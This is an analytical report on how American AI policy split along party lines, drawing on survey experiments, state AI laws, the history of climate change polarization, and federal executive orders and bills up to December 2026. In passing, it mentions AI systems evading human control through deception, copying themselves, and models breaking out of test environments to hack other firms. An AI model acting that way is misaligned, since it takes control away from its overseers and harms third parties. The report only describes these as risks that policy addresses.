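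Strong arguments lose influence as the parties move apart. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, varied the strength of the arguments people read and how far apart the parties seemed. People favored the position with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, but followed their own party when the parties seemed far apart, even if its argument was weaker. They also felt more confident in the opinions they formed when the parties seemed far apart. For AI safety advocates, this means a good argument for testing AI models has more influence before the parties take opposite sides than afterward.

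### Few experiments on AI cues

The obvious test would be to describe an AI policy, tell some people that Trump supports it and others that a leading Democrat does, and compare their opinions of it. Such experiments appear to be very rare, though several studies come close.

For example, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested party labels on a chatbot instead of a policy. In an online experiment in the winter of 2025–26, some participants read a warning that the chatbot favored the party they opposed. Others also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. As the title indicates, the chatbot was less persuasive when it seemed biased. Party labels can therefore affect how people treat an AI product, but someone can distrust a chatbot without having a view on whether the government should test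 it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that varied whether participants read about Democratic or Republican candidates using AI deceptively. The survey also asked whether governments should immediately stop the development and use of powerful AI. In one sample of 1,477 people, who on average liked Republicans much more than Democrats, about 41% said yes. But neither party took a position on such a ban in the experiment.

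Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran another experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, to study why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they report that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. If so, party leaders would gain less from making AI a campaign theme.

Outside the laboratory, the timing of one change in opinion fits the idea of party cues. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily survey of American opinion, found that Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Trump's election, and stayed higher. The study suggests that people may like powerful new technologies more when their own party is in power. But a Republican might simply trust a Republican government to handle AI, without following any cue about AI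 policy. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't assign people to hear different messages.

### How AI bills divided state legislators

Legislators can split over an AI bill because it reminds them of an older fight in which they already know their side, even if party leaders haven't announced a position on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied how this happened in American state legislatures, using a survey of legislators and the records of AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

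In December 2021, researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered topics such as policing, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, not loss of control over advanced AI.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and the researchers found no significant party difference on this question. However, with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap there would have needed to be roughly 18 points to be significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate one.

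On more specific questions, the gaps between the parties were too large to be explained by the small sample alone. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and on autonomous weapons the figures were 65% and 29%. The parties differed little on self-driving cars, where 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans saw more risk than benefit.

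The researchers then looked at four cases, one of which covers two successive Illinois laws.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must notify applicants and get consent before using AI to review video interviews | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely solely on AI to select people for in-person interviews must report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed |
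| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition systems for police and public schools, with interim rules | Bipartisan, with Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues use these cases and the survey to identify four "partisan triggers", features of a proposal that can set the parties against each other.

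One factor is how supporters define the problem. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, which other legislators disputed. The Republican sponsor then shifted to arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. Legislators could agree on this even if they disagreed about racism. In Illinois, the first law was about privacy and transparency, but the second was about bias, and some Republican support disappeared.

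The choice of policy tool matters too. Republicans in the survey leaned toward light oversight, and the 2019 Illinois law required little of employers beyond notice and consent. Two years later, some Republicans objected that a reporting requirement would burden small businesses, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

Legislators also react to the groups that turn up to argue. In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce, among others, opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The next year, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses, both from the security technology industry, opposed it. Industry can also push Republicans toward regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies whose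 business the software threatened, helped write the Idaho bill and lobbied for it.

The last trigger is the policy area, or "subsystem", which means the legislators, interest groups and habitual arguments that surround a subject such as insurance or policing. AI touches many subjects, so a bill's supporters have some choice about which subsystem to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which advocates choose an institution such as a court or a legislature, except that here they choose what the issue is about. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it less of a fight about policing. In Idaho, supporters presented a bill as being about how government uses technology, and a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described the state's trouble with an algorithm in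 its Medicaid program.

The triggers help describe what happened, but five laws are too few to show how much each one mattered. Colorado's two laws differed in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area. The facial recognition law was the stricter of the two and drew more Republican support, which counts against any simple rule that mild laws win both parties' votes. One possible reason is that it restrained government while the insurance law restrained business, but that wouldn't explain why both parties backed the first Illinois law. The researchers examined only bills that passed, so they could not observe those that failed because of partisan conflict.

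Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could vote for a notice requirement because it cost businesses little and implied that using AI was acceptable, while Democrats could vote for it as a first step toward stricter rules. The disagreement would emerge once someone proposed those rules. The researchers think this began after 2022, as AI companies coordinated their lobbying more and legislators moved on to stronger measures.

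The first version of the Idaho law would have required proof that the software was free of bias. To win over opponents, the sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the public access. AI safety advocates who want binding tests for frontier models may be offered a similar compromise, in which members of both parties vote to make companies disclose what they do but not to make them change it.

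## How did climate change become partisan in the United States, and does AI resemble it?

Climate change is the best-documented American case of voters splitting by party over a scientific issue after politicians had already split. In 1990 Democrats and Republicans reported similar levels of worry about global warming. By 2010 they were further apart on it than on any other national problem on a long Gallup list that included health care, terrorism and illegal immigration.

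### A unanimous vote, then a split

*A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Each poll asked how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, and Guber combined the answers into a worry score from 0 to 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, sex, race, education and income. The difference was about 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Members of Congress had been splitting by party on environmental votes since at least the 1970s, so voters took a long time to follow them.

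In 1997 the Clinton administration was negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. On July 25 the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). According to *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003), the resolution said the Senate would not ratify a treaty that required cuts from the United States but not from developing countries, or one that would seriously harm the economy. It was non-binding and had 65 sponsors, according to an article by the Republican politician Jack Kemp in the Congressional Record (1997).

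Senators who wanted a better treaty and senators who wanted no treaty could both vote for that. The vote is good evidence that the parties agreed about what climate policy must not cost, but poor evidence that they agreed on having a climate policy. The same caution applies to the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws in 2025, because senators who rejected a plan to punish states may still disagree about what Congress should do instead.

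Voters began to divide within months. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources, describes two surveys by Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook. They interviewed 688 adults in September and early October 1997, just before a White House conference started a burst of news coverage and advertising, and another 725 between late December and February, after the Kyoto meeting. Opinion among the public as a whole hardly changed. Before the debate, 77% thought the world had been getting warmer, and afterward 79% did.

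Strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart, however. Before the debate, 72% of strong Democrats and 68% of strong Republicans thought warming had been occurring, a gap of 4 points. Afterward the figures were 86% and 69%, a gap of 17. On whether warming would continue, the gap grew from 8 points to 21, mainly because strong Republicans fell from 67% to 55%. Strong partisans were only a fraction of each sample, so chance could explain part of any single change, but the gap grew on all four questions the researchers report.

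The change came mostly from people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming. Among them, the partisan gap on whether warming had been occurring grew from 1 point to 20, compared with 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. This is consistent with Zaller's model. The better-informed had probably heard the party cues already, and everyone else then heard them during a few months of heavy coverage that set a Democratic president and vice president against prominent Republicans. In later surveys, though, the people who claim to understand the issue best are the most divided.

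### From Bush to the present

Climate change played little part in the 2000 presidential campaign, but in March 2001 President George W. Bush dropped plans to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, and he then abandoned the Kyoto treaty. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz wrote a now-notorious memo that, according to Guber, was meant to help Republican candidates reassure voters that they cared about the environment, despite a party platform that implied otherwise. Such advice suggests that Republican strategists did not yet think open hostility to environmental protection was safe.

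Gallup has asked for decades whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The 1998 figures below come from Guber, those for 2001 to 2010 from McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (The gaps use unrounded figures where the source gives them.)

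| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

On this question, most of the growth in the partisan gap up to 2008 came from Democrats, who rose 30 points in ten years while Republicans fell about 5. Republicans then dropped 13 points in two years and have hardly moved since, so nearly all the growth after 2010 also came from Democrats. This differs from the usual account, in which Republicans turned against climate science.

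Former vice president Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Around that time, 75% of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him. In 2007, he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television stories about climate change, and in more than half of those on Fox News.

The steepest Republican fall, about 11 points, came between the Gallup polls of March 2008 and March 2009. Between those polls, Barack Obama won the presidency and the financial crisis struck. Democrats also fell, by more than 7 points, so the economy may have pushed everyone in the same direction. The Republican fall came too early to be a reaction to the fight over cap-and-trade, a plan to limit total emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor, and the Senate never voted on it. By the 2010 election the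 Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, had grown strong enough that skepticism about climate change became a litmus test for Republican candidates.

The parties have since grown further apart on nearly every climate question. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity for rising temperatures. In March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, and only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, a record low. A Pew survey that month, which also let people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming, found a 54-point gap on human causes, according to *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* from NCSE, a nonprofit that supports science teaching. In the same survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*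 (2026) reports that the gap on that question has not been below 51 points in the decade Pew has asked it.

### Manufactured doubt or the wrong messengers?

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap blame the partisan divide over climate change mostly on organized opponents. In their account, conservative think tanks began attacking climate science in the early 1990s, when a growing worldwide environmental movement looked like a threat to free markets. The think tanks used money from oil and coal companies and conservative foundations to promote a small group of scientists who disputed the mainstream findings. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, those scientists became more visible in congressional hearings and major newspapers. Reporters who felt obliged to present two sides gave them more attention than their standing among scientists justified.

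The evidence for the first part of this account is strong. McCright and Dunlap traced the think tanks' activities between 1990 and 1997, their links with the dissenting scientists, and those scientists' appearances before and after 1994. But they set out to explain why climate policy was defeated, and its opponents won in Washington without turning the public against it. In 1998, after most of this activity, polls still found that a strong majority of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify the Kyoto treaty.

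McCright and Dunlap later studied the public, combining ten annual Gallup polls of about 1,000 people each to test whether party predicted opinion more strongly as the years passed. It did on all four questions, and so did ideology, even after they adjusted for education, income, religiosity and other traits. They also found that self-reported understanding was linked to belief in opposite directions in the two parties, contrary to what climate communicators had hoped. Among Democrats, 79% of those who said they understood global warming very well thought it had begun, compared with 62% of other Democrats. Among Republicans, the figures were 37% and 44%. These results establish that voters divided, and they fit the idea that people listen to their own side's leaders. But the surveys did not measure who had heard the think tanks' arguments, so they can't show that those arguments caused the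 division.

*Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, summarizes their research on news coverage, which found less climate denial than the usual story of manufactured doubt would suggest. Between 1984 and 2014, people or groups denying climate science appeared in at most 25% of news articles about climate change. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages involved denial, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. References to scientific uncertainty fell from about 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of the stories at some points, and 90 to 100% of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republican messages were fewer and more mixed. Under Bush, less than 20% of them cast doubt on the science.

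So a typical Republican who followed the news heard about climate change largely from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that this made Republicans more skeptical. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014, and used software to count party leaders' messages in the news over the same period. Skepticism rose after Democratic messages increased, as would be expected if those messages repel Republicans. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more skeptical answers.

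The experiment shows that the effect exists, but its sample doesn't represent the country. The timing test is less conclusive because an approaching climate bill would put more Democrats in the news and also set off lobbying, talk radio campaigns and donor pressure, which a count of news stories would mostly miss. Counting stories also treats all messages as equally persuasive. Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which introduces a response to the essay by the writer George Marshall, includes the objection that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who has to mention every uncertainty.

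In Gallup's figures, Democrats moved toward the scientific consensus about twice as far as Republicans moved away from it between 2001 and 2008, when Republican politicians' messages were mixed and Gore was at his most prominent. Democrats following their own leaders would account for most of the widening gap, even if Republicans weren't reacting against Gore. The large Republican shift away from the consensus came as Obama took office. By Merkley and Stecula's own count, Republican politicians also became more hostile to climate science and policy during his presidency, so Republican voters may have been following their own leaders too. Guber found that worry about air and water pollution fell along with worry about warming between 2007 and 2010, so a reaction against Gore can't fully explain the decline in those years either.

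Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, supports the idea that the two accounts share. Conservatives who followed the news more closely doubted climate change more, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Tesler also found that opinion about warming varied with what political leaders were saying, across periods, countries and experimental groups. Conservative distrust of science in general would not produce that pattern.

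The two accounts mostly explain different things. McCright and Dunlap better explain why Congress failed to act and where Republican politicians got their arguments, and Merkley and Stecula concede that the denial campaign may have influenced officeholders. The evidence favors party leaders over think tanks as the direct influence on voters, but it doesn't establish how much of that influence came from Democratic leaders and how much from Republican leaders.

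The two explanations imply different strategies for advocates. If McCright and Dunlap are right, opponents with money at stake will organize as soon as a cause reaches the national agenda, however tactful its supporters are, and advocates should prepare for that early. If Merkley and Stecula are right, advocates have more control, and should recruit respected conservatives and keep famous Democrats in the background. Merkley and Stecula also warn that when an issue gains attention, it attracts politicians.

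### AI compared with climate change

In September 2026, Trump compared fears about AI with fears about climate change to dismiss both. AI shares only some features of the climate case, so whether the comparison holds depends on which features made climate change partisan.

The climate and AI debates are most alike in their concern about foreign competition. The first condition of the Senate's 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution was that developing countries accept limits too, and the most common objection to slowing AI is that China won't. The argument won votes from both parties in 1997. In Politico's May 2026 poll, it split Trump's MAGA supporters evenly between those who favored safety and those who favored speed. Like climate negotiators, AI safety advocates therefore have to show that other countries would be bound as well.

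**Industry opposition** is strong in both cases but less united in AI. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposite sides in the 2026 campaign. A divided industry does not rule out polarization, because the fossil fuel industry also split. After Kyoto, many oil and coal companies stopped attacking climate science and began advertising their concern for the environment, with ExxonMobil the notable exception. This angered conservative activists, who kept attacking the science without them, and the largest gaps between the parties on climate change came afterward.

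**Warnings from the industry itself** are a sharper difference. Amodei and other AI executives have said their products might cause a catastrophe, while no head of a major oil company was saying this about his in 1997. Such warnings make it harder to present concern about AI as hostility to business or technology, but accelerationists charge that a company issuing them wants rules to protect its own position. Still, the Axios ranking showed almost no party gap in Anthropic's reputation, so the warnings had not yet made the company a party symbol.

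**The messengers** also differ. Nobody on the safety side has Gore's combination of fame, party history and identification with the issue, and both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice have called for a ban on superintelligence. The dominant party figure in the AI debate is Trump, who is enthusiastic about the technology. If party leaders repel their opponents, his enthusiasm should make Democrats more worried, and the gap could grow without any Republican becoming calmer. Climate opinion shifted in much this way for most of the past 25 years, with Democrats changing their views more than Republicans.

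Voters would see the costs of climate policy, such as higher utility bills. During the Kyoto debate in 1997, the share willing to pay higher bills to reduce air pollution fell from 77% to 72%. Requiring a few companies to test their AI models costs households almost nothing directly, and limits on data centers may even appeal to people who worry about their electricity bills. By contrast, the losses from a long pause in AI development would include new medicines and economic growth. Those losses would be large if accelerationists are right, but hard for voters to notice.

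Visible harm does less to prevent partisan division than one might expect. In February 2010, when a blizzard hit Washington, Senator James Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo and call it Al Gore's new home. Unusually warm winters do raise concern about climate change, by at least 5 points in each of the three that Gallup identifies, yet in 2026 only a fifth of Republicans told Pew that climate change was already harming people. Data centers, chatbots and lost jobs are easier to see than a changing climate, and voters in both parties may well keep agreeing about them. Loss of control over AI is harder to see, and if an AI system did cause serious damage, the parties could disagree about whether to blame the AI, its maker or a careless user.

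Scientists agreed about climate change far more than AI researchers agree about extinction or loss of control. Opponents of AI rules can therefore quote real disagreement among experts instead of manufacturing doubt. But expert disagreement alone doesn't seem to produce a party divide. In the news coverage that Merkley studied, about 40% of the stories on genetically modified food that quoted any expert included a dissenting one, compared with 17% for climate change. Yet genetically modified food never divided the parties nearly as much, perhaps because few politicians took it up. Politicians had already taken up AI by 2026, when both parties were writing bills and most of the members of Congress whom NOTUS could classify had taken a side.

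### What the analogy predicts

The small party gaps in worry about AI (1 to 7 points in the polls of 2025 and 2026) could still widen as they did on climate change, where strong partisans differed by only 4 points in September 1997 on whether the world was warming. If AI follows the same path, a prominent fight over a specific law or treaty, with a president on one side, would widen the gap within months while the national totals barely changed. The division would also spread from policy to facts. Democrats and Republicans already disagree to some extent about whether to regulate AI, and they would later disagree about whether AI systems can escape human control at all. This could happen faster than it did with climate change, since politicians appeared in two-thirds of news stories by 2016, up from about a third in the late 1970s.

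Climate change is only one case, and people remember it because it went so badly, so it is weak evidence for predicting whether AI will become partisan. Carmines and Stimson thought most new issues never become party issues, but few people write histories of those issues.

The observation that would count most against the analogy is a public that knows where the parties stand on AI and still doesn't divide. Suppose pollsters re-interviewed the same people after a year of open conflict between the parties, and looked only at those who could correctly say which party favored stricter rules. If the gap in their worry about AI were still below 10 points, AI would have departed from the climate pattern. (A little over three years after Kyoto, the gap on whether warming had begun was 11 points among all partisans, including those who paid no attention.)

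Some evidence of this kind already exists. In the Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition to new data centers nearby rose 15 points in four months of 2026, contrary to the president's policy. By comparison, the share of Republicans who thought global warming had begun never rose by more than 4 points in a year between 2001 and 2010. But people can object to a nearby data center without having any view on the dangers of AI. The same shift on a question about severe harms from AI would be much stronger evidence.

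## How did US federal AI policy become tied to the parties?

In 2023 and 2024, Democrats and Republicans in Congress wrote several AI bills together. In September 2023, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a license from a new oversight body. Republican John Thune, who later led his party in the Senate, joined Democrat Amy Klobuchar on an AI accountability bill, though he had not supported her bills on competition in the tech industry.

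Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, saw the main divide as one between people who trust the government to write good AI rules and people who expect rules to protect large companies from smaller rivals. Both groups included members of both parties. The Democratic senator Michael Bennet wanted a federal AI agency, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had floated a similar idea. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren both preferred to give existing agencies more resources. (Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which has lobbied for the second view.)

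Obernolte also chaired the House's AI task force, which was evenly divided between the parties and published its recommendations in December 2024. By then Trump had won an election on a promise to repeal Biden's AI order, so cooperation in the House outlasted any agreement between the parties' leaders. But members gave up little by cooperating, since the joint bills on AI oversight didn't become law. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a joint AI bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

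### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects ranging from consumer fraud to government hiring. Its strictest rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such a threat: making it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third example, loss of control, is the harm that most distinguishes AI safety advocates from other critics of the industry.

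Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government had written guidance on testing, the reports had to cover any tests a company had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

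The order set a temporary threshold based on computing power. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. These numbers fit together, because the smallest reportable cluster, running flat out, would reach the main threshold in under two weeks:

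10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. At 40% of that maximum, the same training run would take 29 days. No publicly known model had used that much computing when Biden signed the order, so the rule targeted the next generation of models.

None of these rules allowed the government to stop a company from releasing a model. A company could report that its model had done alarmingly well on a test about biological weapons and still release it.

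Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry to meet national defense needs. Many Republicans thought this stretched the law too far. Trump had used the act in 2020 to get ventilators made, but he was responding to a pandemic, which was a more familiar kind of emergency than the training of an AI model. Republicans also argued that the reporting rules would slow American companies.

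Other parts of the order gave Republicans reasons to object that were unrelated to catastrophic risk. One of its eight guiding principles committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights" and cited an earlier Biden order on racial equity. Another promised workers a say, "including through collective bargaining". State legislators who could agree on transparency had already divided over bias, and the order covered both issues.

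### How "safety" came to sound like "woke"

The meaning of "AI safety" was also changing. Axios recounted in 2024 that researchers had adopted the phrase about a decade earlier to describe the fear that an advanced AI would develop goals hostile to humanity. Worries about biased algorithms followed. After ChatGPT's release, the phrase also covered the guardrails that companies add to chatbots to limit hate speech and falsehoods.

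These guardrails sometimes caused errors. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of America's founders as people of various races, and Google suspended its ability to draw people. Many conservatives took such errors as proof that the big AI companies were building "woke" products. Elon Musk led an effort to redefine safe AI as AI with fewer limits on what it may say. A Republican voter who heard in 2024 that Democrats wanted AI safety could reasonably have thought of those pictures rather than tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons.

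As early as December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 said that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the party supported AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The platform didn't mention tests for weapons or loss of control.

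### What Trump repealed and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, "hours after returning to the White House" (O'Brien, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In it, he directed senior advisers, including David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). He also asked for an action plan.

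Under Biden, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept the institute's main job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

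The action plan, released on July 23, 2025, directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it backed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, a long-standing request of safety researchers. On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy language models only if the models are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. One of the order's examples of what to avoid is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers.

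| Function | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | AI Safety Institute, by voluntary agreement | CAISI, by voluntary agreement |
| Reports on the largest training runs | Compulsory | Ended with the repeal |
| Guidance on AI risk | Included bias and misinformation | Continued, with an instruction to remove references to diversity and misinformation |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Required for federally funded research | Continued, with a call for stronger enforcement |
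| Equity and civil rights | A guiding principle | Dropped, then replaced by rules against "woke AI" |

Safety advocates lost the reporting rule, the only compulsory item that applied specifically to frontier developers. Most of the technical work continued under a different name. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces CAISI's testing of models before release directly to the Biden administration. Members of both parties also sponsored a long-standing bill to make the center permanent, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the bill's text in the Great American AI Act, a broad draft law from June 2026.

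### Anthropic and the order of June 2026

The administration's relations with Anthropic were worse than its treatment of CAISI would suggest. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering to obtain rules that would hurt startups, and blamed it for a wave of state AI laws. Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's action plan and had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

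That military work led to a more serious dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let its products be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic sued.

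The October quarrel was about whether the government should regulate AI companies, and the February one was about whether an AI company could restrict the government. Someone who wants mandatory safety tests could still think that elected officials, rather than a contractor, should decide how the military uses AI. But both quarrels set Trump against Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety, which made it easier for each side's supporters to see AI safety as an anti-Trump cause. Even so, Anthropic's reputation had not yet split by party in May 2026.

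In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company initially restricted access to it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterward among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. The House Republican Policy Committee's one-page summary of the next executive order (2026) cites an article about Mythos.

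Trump planned to sign that order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he didn't like parts of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from tech industry leaders, including Sacks, who had by then left his White House post (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft asked for 90 days of government access to advanced models before publication. The version Trump signed on June 2 asked for about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

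Developers could choose whether to take part. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, those who did would share certain models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. The order (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (renamed the Department of War by Trump) and Homeland Security leading roles in setting up the arrangement. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House contrasted its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with Biden's approach, which it called top-down. Democratic Representative Don Beyer criticized the order for still leaving so much to the companies.

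Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order as the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI. It was the first only among Trump's orders. Biden's order had already compelled companies to report test results, though it had not asked them to hand over the models themselves. Trump's order did ask for the models, but it required less of companies than Biden's had.

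Oversight grew during the autumn, even though Trump spent part of September calling AI fears a hoax. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe a Democratic bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

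### Three bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans (Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin) and three Democrats (Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) as sponsors of the version introduced on July 23. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, which Bullock considered the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

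A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) shows what each side could claim from the July version. The bill gave the commerce secretary emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the restriction. In return, the bill barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

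By December Trahan had a revised bill that left stronger state laws in place. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor, though Trahan said the two were still talking. The change probably reduced Republican support for the bill, since many in the party wanted a single national rule. The election may also have mattered, because Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January, which gave them less reason to compromise.

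| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Republican sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | None | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | None | Independent organizations | Government approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

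The SAFE AI Act, the bill with a Republican sponsor, is also the strictest. It would make companies liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and the sponsors had released only a draft for comment.

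Maloy, who represents Utah, presented the bill in terms that a conservative could use at home. She said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" and that the bill left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. In the same announcement, Jacobs talked about companies whose models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Neither Maloy nor Jacobs mentioned equity. One Republican's support is far from enough to show that the party would accept such a law, but it counts against the idea that only weak bills can attract both parties.

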